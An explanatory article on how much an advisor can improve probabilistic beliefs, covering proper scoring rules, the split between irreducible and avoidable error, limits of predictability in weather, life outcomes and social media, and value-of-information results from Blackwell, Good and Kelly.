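# How much can an advisor improve beliefs about uncertain events?

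## What does it mean to improve a belief about an uncertain event?

People often have to form beliefs about events whose outcomes nobody can know yet, such as whether it will rain on Saturday, who will win an election, or whether a treatment will work. An advisor is any person, crowd, market or AI system whose statement someone might use to revise such a belief. Advisors can improve these beliefs only up to a limit, because part of the error in a forecast comes from the event and would remain however good the forecaster was. Finding that limit requires a way to score beliefs. Many scoring methods come from meteorology, where *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed what is now the best-known score.

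People usually make a belief precise by stating it as a probability and updating it on evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman 2024), a doctoral thesis in computer science, gives a medical example. A disease affects 0.1% of people, so a patient who knows nothing else should put their chance of having it at 0.1%. A doctor then runs a test that comes up positive ten times as often in people with the disease as in people without it. If the result is positive, the odds go from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1%. The doctor's report is a simple form of advice because it gives the patient a reason to change their probability. A bare opinion ("I'd put it at 1%") is advice too. Whether the new probability is better than the old one depends on what "better" means.

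### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 70% loses 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't. Averaged over many events, a lower score is better, and a person who says 50% every time gets exactly 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's own version added the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so his figures are twice as large.)

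The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. With the sign flipped so that lower is again better, a forecast of 70% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who was certain and wrong scores 1 under the Brier score and infinity under the logarithmic score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares this forecaster to a gambler who has staked everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game.

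Some rules that look just as sensible reward exaggeration. In another of Neyman's examples, Skylar believes that tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Suppose her payment equals the probability she reported for the weather that occurs. She can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 if she reports her real beliefs, but 0.70 if she claims that sun is certain.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, and a single event is enough to see it. For a forecaster who believes that the event has a 70% chance, the expected scores are these:

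| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score (sign flipped) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 0.80 | 0.220 | 0.639 |
| 0.99 | 0.294 | 1.389 |

Both columns are lowest when forecasters report the probability they believe. This gives them an incentive to be honest only if the reward is proportional to the score, and a prize for first place removes that incentive. In the first football prediction tournament run by MacKay's mathematics department at York, MacKay was leading with a few games to go and switched to much more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. These turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the head of department, in second place, had been submitting all along.

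### The part of the error that advice can reach

Let p be the probability of the event and q the probability that the person states. With probability p the event happens and the person loses (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't, and the person loses q². The expected Brier score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

where the last step adds and subtracts p². The quantity p(1 − p) does not contain q. Nothing the person says can change it, so no advisor can change it either. This is the irreducible error, which peaks at 0.25 for an even chance and vanishes only when the event is certain or impossible. The quantity (q − p)² is the cost of believing the wrong number, and it is the most that advice can remove. *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) uses the names "irreducible loss" and "epistemic loss" for the two parts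 and gives the same split for any proper rule, with a different measure of distance in place of the square.

If p = 0.7, the irreducible error is 0.21. Someone who says 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25, and a perfect advisor who moves them to 0.7 reduces that by 0.04, or 16%. Someone who says 0.8 has an expected score of 0.22 and can improve by only 0.01. Someone who says 0.2 has an expected score of 0.46, more than half of which is avoidable. How much advice can help depends mostly on how wrong the person was to begin with. Because the avoidable error is the square of the distance from p, moving halfway to p removes three quarters of it.

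The choice of score also matters, especially for rare events. The patient who stays at 0.1% when the correct probability is 1% is off by a factor of ten. Under the Brier score, this mistake adds less than 0.0001 to an irreducible error of 0.0099, an increase of less than 1%. Under the logarithmic score, it adds about a quarter to the irreducible error. Neyman recommends the logarithmic score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. A claim that advice "barely improves accuracy" can therefore be true under the Brier score but misleading under the logarithmic score.

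All of this takes p as given. It is harder to say what determines p for a real election or illness, and the answer depends on what evidence is available.

### Calibration and resolution

Nobody ever observes p. What a forecaster does have is a record of statements and outcomes, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to take the Brier score of such a record apart. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability and work out how often the event happened in each group. Then

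Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and how often the event happened when they gave it. Meteorologists call this "reliability", although a smaller value is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often the event happened at each stated probability and how often it happened overall, so it measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Outcome uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency. It equals the score of someone who forecasts f every time.

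Here is an invented record of 100 days, 30 of them rainy:

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Rainy days | Share rainy | Adds to calibration error | Adds to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% | 0 | 0.0200 |
| 40% | 20 | 7 | 35% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.0120 | 0.0270 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.0125 | 0.0475 |

Outcome uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the Brier score is 0.0125 − 0.0475 + 0.21 = 0.175. The forecaster's main fault is saying 80% when 60% would be right. Siegert shows that calibration error equals the drop in the score from replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency of the event when that probability was given. Here, that replacement lowers the score to 0.1625. To lower it further, the forecaster has to get better at telling wet days from dry ones.

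Brier's 1950 paper contains a real case of the same fault. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained only half the time when the forecaster had said 80% or more. Brier also works through ten forecasts, three of them for rainy days. On the 0-to-1 scale, saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21, the best score any constant forecast could get, and saying 20% every time would have scored 0.22. These scores match the identity with the observed frequency in place of p. The actual forecasts did much better, scoring 0.095.

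Some of the error that comes from uncertainty about an outcome can be removed, and that part can be large. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) describes a population in which half the cases have a 90% chance of the event and half have a 10% chance. A forecaster who says 50% for every case is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the time, and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who can tell the two groups apart, and says 90% or 10% accordingly, scores 0.09. A good enough advisor could therefore remove 0.16 of the first forecaster's error, which a calibration check would not detect.

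An advisor can become better calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its hit rate more closely, while its forecasts get worse overall. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method for recalibrating image classifiers, which are programs that assign a probability to each possible label for a picture. On a standard set of images with ten labels, the method cut the average calibration error to about a seventh of its former value. But it also weakened the classifiers' ability to discriminate so much that their Brier score more than doubled, and the share of wrong labels rose from about 5% to 11%.

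### Why one outcome says almost nothing

Suppose again that an event has a 70% chance, and that one person says 70% and another says 80%. If the event happens, the person who said 80% gets the better score (0.04 against 0.09), and someone who had claimed certainty would have done better still. So the less accurate belief scores better 70% of the time. The accurate belief scores better only on average, because the person who said 80% does worse by a larger margin when the event doesn't happen.

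The improvement also takes many events to show. Over a series of such events, the person who says 70% scores better than the person who says 80% as long as the event happens less than 75% of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts. If the events are independent, it takes a little over 200 of them for the person who says 70% to have about a 95% chance of scoring better.

Some kinds of event happen too rarely to provide a record of that length. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how many elections it would take to tell good forecasters from bad ones, using assumptions that favour a quick answer. They first compared a forecaster who calls the winner correctly 75% of the time with a pundit who flips a coin. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead and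 the pundit has a 12.5% chance; the other half of the time, both are right or both are wrong. The forecaster's chance of being ahead reaches 95% after 24 elections, or 96 years. They then compared Brier scores for a contest in which one side truly has an 89% chance of winning. A forecaster who says 89% needs 28 years to outscore the coin-flipper reliably, and 2,588 years to outscore a rival who says 85%.

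Counting each state as a separate test adds less evidence than the number of states suggests, because polling errors tend to run in the same direction across states in a given year. In the formula Grimmer and colleagues derive, the uncertainty from this shared error shrinks only with more elections, not with more states.

Improving a belief therefore has to mean improving its expected score. A person who moved from 50% to 70% on good grounds improved their belief even if the event didn't happen, while a person who jumped to 99% and was right may have been lucky. Advisors also need to be compared on the same events. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of events mix up the forecaster's skill with how predictable the events were. For example, a forecaster in a desert can score better than a more skilled forecaster in a rainy town by predicting dry weather every day.

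### Knowing more and reasoning better

An advisor can improve a belief by supplying new evidence or by drawing a more accurate conclusion from the same evidence. The second ability is called a processing edge. Suppose a couple planning a three-day hike sees a forecast with a 30% chance of rain on each day and concludes that they have a 30% chance of getting wet. A friend who knows nothing more about the weather points out that they need all three days to stay dry. If the days are independent, the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, which leaves a 66% chance of rain at some point. (Wet days tend to cluster, so the true figure is probably lower, but it can't be below 30%.) If 66% is correct, accepting the friend's correction lowers the couple's expected Brier score from about 0.35 to 0.23, a reduction of more than a third.

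Now suppose a second friend has seen this morning's updated forecast, which has a storm arriving on the second day. This friend has an informational edge, meaning evidence about the event that the couple lacks. Given this update, 66% is no longer the best available probability, and even a couple whose arithmetic was perfect would want to hear about the storm. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) prove in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, such evidence never worsens the expected score of someone who uses it correctly.

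An advisor with "no informational edge" can't offer new evidence, such as the storm warning, but may still help with the arithmetic. How much the advisor can contribute depends on how well the person was already using the evidence. The couple were using it badly, whereas a professional forecaster with the same three numbers would have learned nothing from the first friend.

Weather services are limited both by how much evidence they have and by how well they can use it. Neyman notes that the United States has only about 1,000 automated surface stations and fewer than 200 Doppler radar towers, so the data are coarse. Even with perfect data, the simulations would strain the world's fastest computers. More stations would provide more evidence, and faster computers or better methods would let forecasters learn more from the evidence they already have.

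General expertise is harder to classify. Neyman extends the medical example to a patient who takes five tests, some positive and some negative. If two of the tests tend to give false positives together, a patient who treats them as independent will change their belief too much. A doctor who knows about the overlap can correct this mistake without knowing anything more about the patient, so the doctor has a processing edge under the definition above. But the doctor learned about the overlap from other patients' results, and a patient who had seen those results could have made the same correction.

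## How much of the error can no advisor remove?

The lowest possible expected Brier score is p(1 − p), the irreducible error. For an election or a child's future school grades, people with different evidence arrive at different values of p, and each value implies its own minimum score. An error can therefore be irreducible relative to the objective chance of the event, to all the evidence that anyone now has, or to one particular set of inputs.

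### The floor set by chance

Some events seem to have a probability that does not depend on what anyone believes. A radioactive atom, for example, has a fixed chance of decaying within a year. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), the philosopher David Lewis worked out how such chances should guide belief.

Suppose someone is certain that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads at noon, and then learns that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. Lewis says they should still give heads a probability of 50% if they remain certain about the chance, because the record matters only as evidence about the chance. Whether they should remain certain is a separate question. But if it is now afternoon and a fairly reliable witness says that the coin landed heads, they should give heads a probability of nearly 100%, even though the chance just before noon was 50%.

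Lewis generalised these answers into the Principal Principle. Let C be a reasonable person's initial degrees of belief, A an event, X the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x, and E any "admissible" evidence that is compatible with X. Then

C(A | X and E) = x

Evidence is admissible if it affects beliefs about the outcome only by changing beliefs about the chance. Lewis offered no full definition, but he counted all facts about history up to time t as admissible, even those that are hard to discover. Someone who knows the chance therefore has the best possible guide to the outcome, unless they can see the outcome itself. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* illustrates this exception with a crystal ball that reliably shows the future, and notes that Lewis later replaced his principle with a variant.

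Even this floor changes over time. Lewis imagines a person who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. Their chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42% at the start, 26% at 11:30 after some bad luck, and 78% at 11:45. The floor for a forecast of their success is 0.24 at 11:00, 0.19 at 11:30, 0.17 at 11:45, and zero once they reach the centre at 11:49.

If the past and the laws of nature settled every outcome, all chances would be 0 or 1 and this floor would be zero. Lewis thought that coin tosses really are chancy, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance. For most events people want advice on, nobody knows the chance, so this floor can't be measured.

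### The floor set by the evidence

In practice, p usually stands for the best prediction from some body of evidence. That evidence could be everything anyone now knows about the event, including what people have told nobody else. No advisor can now beat the best possible prediction from all of this, though someone might later, with new evidence. Statisticians usually have in mind a fixed list of inputs instead, such as the answers to a survey.

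Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, give an exact definition for a fixed list. Take all the people who have identical values on every input. Their outcomes will still differ, and the best prediction for each of them is the group's average outcome. This gives

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

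Irreducible error is the variance of outcomes within such groups, averaged over the population. Learning error is the average squared gap between the prediction and the group's true average. For a yes-or-no outcome, the group's average is p and its variance is p(1 − p), so this decomposition is the scoring identity again, with the inputs made explicit.

Adding evidence splits the groups more finely and lowers the floor. Another of Lewis's examples shows by how much. Someone is unsure whether a coin has a 35%, 50% or 80% chance of landing heads, and divides their belief as follows:

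| Chance of heads | Belief that this is the chance | Floor if it is |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 22% | 0.228 |
| 50% | 27% | 0.250 |
| 80% | 51% | 0.160 |
| Weighted average: 62% | 100% | 0.199 |

Until they learn more, they should give heads 62%, with a floor of 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236. An advisor who told them the chance would lower the expected score to 0.199. The general rule is

p(1 − p) = average of P(1 − P) + variance of P

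where P is the probability after the new evidence arrives. A variance is never negative, so evidence can't raise the floor on average, although it can in a single case. If the chance turns out to be 50%, the person faces a floor of 0.25, higher than before. An event can therefore be "genuinely uncertain" to someone with one body of evidence and nearly settled to someone with another.

### School grades and evictions

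In 2017 a group of sociologists set up a public test of how well anyone could predict people's lives from a fixed set of inputs. The test, called the Fragile Families Challenge, used data from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000 (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The 160 teams received data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables per family covering the child's birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also saw six outcomes from when the child was 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict the same outcomes for other families.

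The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 0 for always predicting the average and 1 for perfect prediction. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that, for yes-or-no outcomes, these values are Brier scores rescaled against the base rate. About 6% of families in the training data had suffered an eviction. Predicting 6% for every family would give a Brier score of about 0.056, and an R² of 0.05 improves that to only about 0.054.

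A simple regression with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. Three of the variables described the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. This suggests that the teams had reached a limit in the data, but they all learned from the same few thousand cases, and having too few cases would also have held them all back.

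To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues conducted 114 interviews with 40 of the families. They chose many children whose grades were far from the most accurate model's prediction. Charles had a predicted average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 but reported 1.75, because that term he was attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games. Lola had a predicted average of 3.04 but got 3.75. Her mother had been through a chaotic period, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and no survey question covered that. Hennessey had said that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest answer available but didn't show that the two fought physically.

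An advisor could have helped with some of these cases. Lola's neighbour knew relevant things that no team in the Challenge knew, and so did anyone who knew what Hennessey's home was like. But Charles moved to the basement years after the last survey the teams could use, so no one could have reported the move when he was nine.

The best R² for grades was 0.19, and even after the interviews, nobody knows how much of the remaining 0.81 was irreducible error and how much was learning error. Data on more families would reduce only the learning error. More variables would reduce the irreducible error but make learning harder. Even if every variable had only two values, 12,942 of them would allow far more combinations than the number of people who have ever lived.

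### Posts on Twitter

Online posts offer much more data than families do. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used 852 million Twitter posts from February 2015 to try to predict how many times users would share a post, given only information available before it appeared. Their best model reached an R² of 0.42, or 0.48 on the posts with complete data. The content of a post was nearly useless for prediction, and the poster's past success alone predicted sharing almost as well as all the variables together. Martin and colleagues concluded that much of the remaining variation was probably random, but granted that someone might find better variables or methods.

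They then built an artificial network of 7 million users in which they controlled how contagious each post was. This let them release the same post from the same user 1,000 times and measure how much its spread varied, which is impossible with a real post. When all posts were equally contagious, a forecaster who knew everything about the starting conditions could reach an R² of 0.93. When contagiousness varied by 15% from post to post, the same forecaster could reach only 0.60, probably because the more contagious posts spread less predictably. A forecaster who has to estimate contagiousness does worse. In one setting, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error in the estimate grew from 20% to 30%.

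Martin and colleagues could calculate this floor because they had put the randomness into the simulation themselves. How well the floor applies to Twitter depends on how closely the simulation resembles Twitter, and they call the simulation a dramatic simplification.

### How far ahead anyone can see

Meteorologists theorize that weather forecasts have a time limit because measurements of the atmosphere always miss small details, and the resulting errors grow and spread to larger scales. Because the smallest errors grow fastest (the "butterfly effect"), each further improvement in the measurements extends forecasts by less. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar limit of about two weeks to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, in whose early atmospheric model errors doubled every five days. It also cites a 2019 estimate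 by Zhang and colleagues that cutting the errors in today's starting data to a tenth would extend useful forecasts for the mid-latitudes to only about 15 days.

Vonich and Hakim challenged this limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting state until GraphCast's forecast came as close as possible to the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and the forecasts adjusted over the longest period kept some skill for 33 days. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments relied on the later weather, which in Lewis's terms is inadmissible evidence. The result is meant to show that such starting states exist. But when Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by 21% at most, so part of the adjustment was probably correcting for GraphCast's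 faults.

AI weather models may also be unsuited to measuring the limit, because slow error growth in them could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that tiny errors grow much more slowly in AI models than in physics-based ones, and traced the difference to training data that leave out fast, small-scale motion. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) describes a similar weakness in four recent models. But AI models now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures of real forecasts, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the theory of predictability itself needs another look.

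Political forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead the event is. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' predictions for about two decades and reported in *Superforecasting* (2015, with Dan Gardner) that their accuracy declined toward chance about five years out. This figure has no theory of error growth behind it comparable to the one for weather. It describes how those experts performed, so a better method might predict events further ahead.

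### Two estimates from 2026

The solar wind is a stream of charged particles from the Sun. Camporeale, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Ambient Solar Wind With a Physics-Informed Learned Inner Boundary*, reconstructed its speed near Earth from 37 inputs, mostly features of solar images, and estimated how much of the variation in speed these inputs leave undetermined. They matched each hour with the ten hours from other periods that had the most similar inputs, and compared the speeds. Since no two hours match exactly, they extended the trend to estimate how much speeds would vary if the inputs were identical. The standard deviation would still be 68 km/s, compared with 90 km/s across all hours, so the inputs leave 57% of the variance undetermined.

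This noise accounts for 72% of the squared error of their main model, but for 90% when they trained the same network only to minimise squared error. The estimated noise is the same in both cases, but they had trained the main model to give extra weight to fast wind, which made its predictions too high on average and added error of another kind. The share of error due to noise therefore depends partly on the model. Retraining removed about a fifth of the main model's squared error without any new evidence.

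A forecaster would need other inputs to get below the estimated floor. Camporeale and colleagues compared hours of fast wind with past situations that looked similar on six features of the current solar image. Slow wind had followed 27% of those past situations. Adding earlier images, a magnetic measure and the wind speed one solar rotation before reduced this to 21%. They say the floor depends on these inputs and on their method, and they expect better observations to lower it. More complex models would not help much, since a linear formula with 38 weights did as well as a network with more than 12,000.

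People can remove some of the error in temperature forecasts by using evidence that already exists. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, studied seven US cities and 7,590 city-days on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. An hour after betting opened on the day before the forecast date, the best single public forecast had a root-mean-square error of 2.70°F. The forecast implied by market prices had an error of 2.44°F, about 10% lower. Its squared error was about 18% lower, so at least that much of the public forecast's squared error was avoidable at the time.

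Most of this improvement required no private information. The market's lead shrank to 3.1% over Crosier's combination of six public forecasts, and to 2.1% over their plain average. The traders may have gained this remaining lead from private evidence or from better use of the public evidence, and we can't tell which from the prices alone. In Miami, where temperatures vary less from day to day, the market did not beat the best public forecast. That forecast's error may be close to the lowest possible there, or the traders may have had nothing to add.

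### Why a floor is hard to prove

The lowest error anyone has achieved is an upper limit on the error that no advisor can remove. The unremovable error might be lower still, by an unknown amount, because other methods or data might predict what past attempts could not. Even the solar-wind estimate, which does not depend on any one model's performance, holds only for the inputs it used.

Proving that no advisor can remove some of the error requires knowing how the outcomes are produced. Martin and colleagues knew this for their artificial network, and physicists arguably know it for radioactive atoms. No one knows it for a child's grades, and no one can rerun a childhood 1,000 times to see how often the grades would differ.

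People have been confidently wrong about such limits before. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that skilful weather forecasting from past data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records, but AI models now do it after training on about 40 years.

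## Can advice without new evidence help a perfect reasoner?

Advice without new evidence cannot help a perfect reasoner, whichever proper scoring rule measures their accuracy. They already give every event exactly the probability that their evidence supports, so their expected error is as low as that evidence allows. Such advice can help only people whose expected error is above that minimum.

### The marginal value of advice

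Let Y be the event, H the evidence the user already has, and A the advice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of any information S, written v(S), as the most it could reduce someone's expected error if they had nothing else to go on but base rates. The marginal value of the advice is then

v(A|H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

This is the expected error of someone who uses H perfectly, minus the expected error of someone who uses both H and A perfectly. It is never negative, because a perfect reasoner can always ignore the advice.

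Now suppose that A is independent of Y given H. This means that hearing the advice would not change the probability of the event for anyone who knows H and reasons correctly:

P(Y | H, A) = P(Y | H)

Because the score is proper, the perfect reasoner's best report is the same with or without the advice. Its expected score is therefore also the same, so v(A|H) = 0.

The converse holds for strictly proper rules: as Kong and Schoenebeck prove, the gain is zero only when the advice never changes the probability.

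The size of the gain depends on the score. Under the Brier score,

v(A|H) = average of (P(Y | H, A) − P(Y | H))²

which is the average squared distance that the advice moves a perfect reasoner. It also equals the expected fall in the variance of Y, by the same identity that showed how evidence lowers the floor.

Under the logarithmic score, the gain is the conditional mutual information I(Y; A|H), which measures how much A reveals about Y to someone who knows H. Mutual information is symmetric, so the gain is also the amount by which learning the outcome would reduce that person's uncertainty about the advice. This reduction can't exceed the initial uncertainty, so the gain can't exceed the entropy of the advice, which measures how uncertain the advice is before H is known. For an advisor who only answers yes or no, the limit is 0.693 per event (the natural logarithm of 2, or one bit). If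 the advisor says yes 99 times out of 100, the limit is 0.056, however well chosen the rare no is.

### Two colleagues with the same record

Suppose a treatment works for half of all patients, and a scan predicts with 80% accuracy whether it will work. A doctor who sees a positive scan should put the chance of success at 80%, and one who sees a negative scan should put it at 20%. Either way, the expected Brier score is 0.16.

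Two colleagues offer their own predictions. A radiologist has looked at the same scan but misreads one result in ten, at random. A haematologist has not seen the scan but has run a blood test that is right 74% of the time, with errors unrelated to the scan's. The radiologist is also right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so the two have identical track records. They are worth very different amounts to a doctor who has a positive scan and knows how each colleague works:

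| | Radiologist | Haematologist |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that are right | 74% | 74% |
| Doctor's probability if the colleague predicts success | 80% | 92% |
| Doctor's probability if the colleague predicts failure | 80% | 58% |
| Expected Brier score with the advice | 0.160 | 0.134 |
| Expected logarithmic score with the advice | 0.500 | 0.422 |
| Marginal value, Brier | 0 | 0.026 |
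| Marginal value, logarithmic | 0 | 0.078 |

The radiologist's prediction correlates with the outcome only because the scan does. If the doctor already has the scan and the radiologist disagrees with her, the radiologist has misread it. The haematologist's blood test reduces the doctor's expected Brier score by 16%. Most of this reduction comes from cases where the blood test contradicts the scan, because the doctor's probability changes most in those cases.

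A track record is therefore a poor guide to what an advisor can add. Amin and colleagues make this point about AI systems, whose benchmark scores measure v(A), the value of the system on its own. They prove that the ratio of v(A|H) to v(A) can be any non-negative number. It can be very large when a disease is rare and a doctor will treat it only if sufficiently confident that the patient has it. The doctor's observations and the AI system's analysis may together justify that confidence even if neither does alone.

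### Blackwell and garbled evidence

The radiologist's prediction is a garbled version of the scan, because anyone could produce it from the scan by adding random mistakes, without knowing anything more about the patient. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed that every decision maker prefers one source of information to another exactly when the second is a garbled version of the first (as summarised by Kosenko, 2021). *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended this finding to sources with infinitely many possible results.

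This extends the zero-gain theorem from forecasts to all decisions. If the advice adds nothing to H, then H and A together are H with random noise attached, and no one can make better decisions with them than with H alone. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an equivalent condition, due to Morris DeGroot, that the better source lowers expected uncertainty at least as much as the other does on every concave measure of uncertainty. The irreducible errors of the Brier and logarithmic scores are two such measures.

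Blackwell's ranking compares sources used one at a time. By that standard, the haematologist and the radiologist are equal, and the scan is better than either, whatever decision a person faces. But someone who already has the scan should ask the haematologist rather than the radiologist.

### Why free evidence doesn't hurt

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence, if each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. For example, why should someone betting on a horse called Eclipse use its probability of winning given everything known about the race, rather than its probability given only that the champion jockey is riding?

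I. J. Good answered this question in 1967 with a proof about decisions. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces its forerunners. In one of these, a 1931 paper, the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson described a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town where pictures are possible only in fine weather. If the trip gains the photographer 100 in fine weather and loses 60 in rain, and the chance of fine weather is 50%, going is worth 20 on average. Staying home is worth nothing, so the photographer should go.

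The photographer can now get a free forecast, which will put the chance of fine weather at either 80% or 20%, with equal probability. Going is worth 68 if the forecast is 80% but would lose 28 if it is 20%, in which case the photographer stays at home, which is worth 0. Waiting for the forecast is therefore worth 34 on average. Good's proof generalises this. A person who waits for free evidence can choose the best act for each possible result, so they can't do worse on average than if they had chosen a single act before seeing it.

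It can be equal, though. If the forecast could only say 55% or 45%, the photographer would go in either case, so the forecast would have no value for this decision. It would still improve the photographer's expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.2475. A strictly proper score improves in expectation whenever the forecast changes the correct probability, even if the change is too small to affect what anyone does.

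Frank Ramsey had proved much the same thing in a two-page note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, which was first published in 1990, decades after his death. L. J. Savage published an independent proof in 1954.

Good's proof assumes that learning the evidence does not itself change what the acts are worth. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography may rationally refuse to learn who the villain is, because knowing would spoil the novel. Forecasts raise a similar problem when the advice changes the event, as when a published warning of a bank's failure causes a run on the bank. The proof also assumes that people have exact probabilities. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) that it does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, at least under the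 main theories of how such people should decide.

### The gambler with a private wire

Information also has monetary value. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire before they become public. The teams are evenly matched and bookmakers still offer even money, so if the wire is always right, the gambler can double their money on every game.

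If the wire is right only 80% of the time, staking everything on each game gives the gambler the highest expected wealth, but they will eventually go broke. Their money grows fastest in the long run, by about 21% per game, if they stake 60% of it each time, which is the chance the wire is right minus the chance it is wrong. Kelly proved that the highest possible growth rate equals the mutual information between the wire's messages and the results.

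The same formula covers a gambler who adds a second wire. If this wire is right 74% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the first wire's, the best growth rate rises to about 31% per game. Over ten games, the gambler's money grows about sevenfold with one wire and fifteenfold with both. On a logarithmic scale, the extra growth is 0.078, the same as the haematologist's figure. But if the second wire is a noisy copy of the first, like the radiologist's reading, no betting system can use it to raise the growth rate above 21%.

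Kelly also showed that the wire adds the same amount when the posted odds are wrong, provided that the bookmaker takes no cut. The gambler then also earns money from other people's mistakes. These results apply to gamblers who reinvest their winnings. A gambler who may bet only one dollar a week should put the whole dollar on the best bet, and mutual information no longer measures the wire's value to them.

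### Evidence and belief can come apart

In the zero-gain theorem, H is the user's evidence, which may support a different probability from the one the user believes. Suppose the doctor has the scan's full record but relies on memory, and says 95% after a positive scan and 5% after a negative one. The expected Brier score is 0.16 + 0.15² = 0.1825. The radiologist, who has seen only the same record, points out that it supports 80% and 20%. Accepting this correction improves the doctor's expected score by 0.0225 without any new evidence, which is nearly as much as a perfect reasoner would gain from the blood test.

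If b is the probability that the user states, the most that advice can take off their expected Brier score is

v(A|H) + average of (b − P(Y | H))²

An informational edge contributes v(A|H). A processing edge can remove the average squared gap between what the user believes and what their evidence supports. That gap is zero for a perfect reasoner, but real people misjudge their own evidence. They can also misuse the advice, for instance by counting the same scan twice, and end up with less accurate beliefs than they had before.

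Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure what information people fail to use. They fit one model that predicts the outcome from a person's decisions alone and another that also uses a further piece of information, then compare how well someone could do by following each model. v(A|H) starts from the person's evidence, but their measure starts from the person's decisions, so a high value can mean either that the person lacked the information or that they had it but used it poorly.

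The same information can help one forecaster more than another. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) compared two statistical models that predicted how far US companies' quarterly earnings would depart from analysts' earlier forecasts. The limited model used a short history of public data, while the richer model used longer histories and could find more complex patterns. Giving both models the current share price, market value and latest monthly return cut the limited model's squared error by 0.60% and the richer model's by 0.14% over 58,807 company-quarters.

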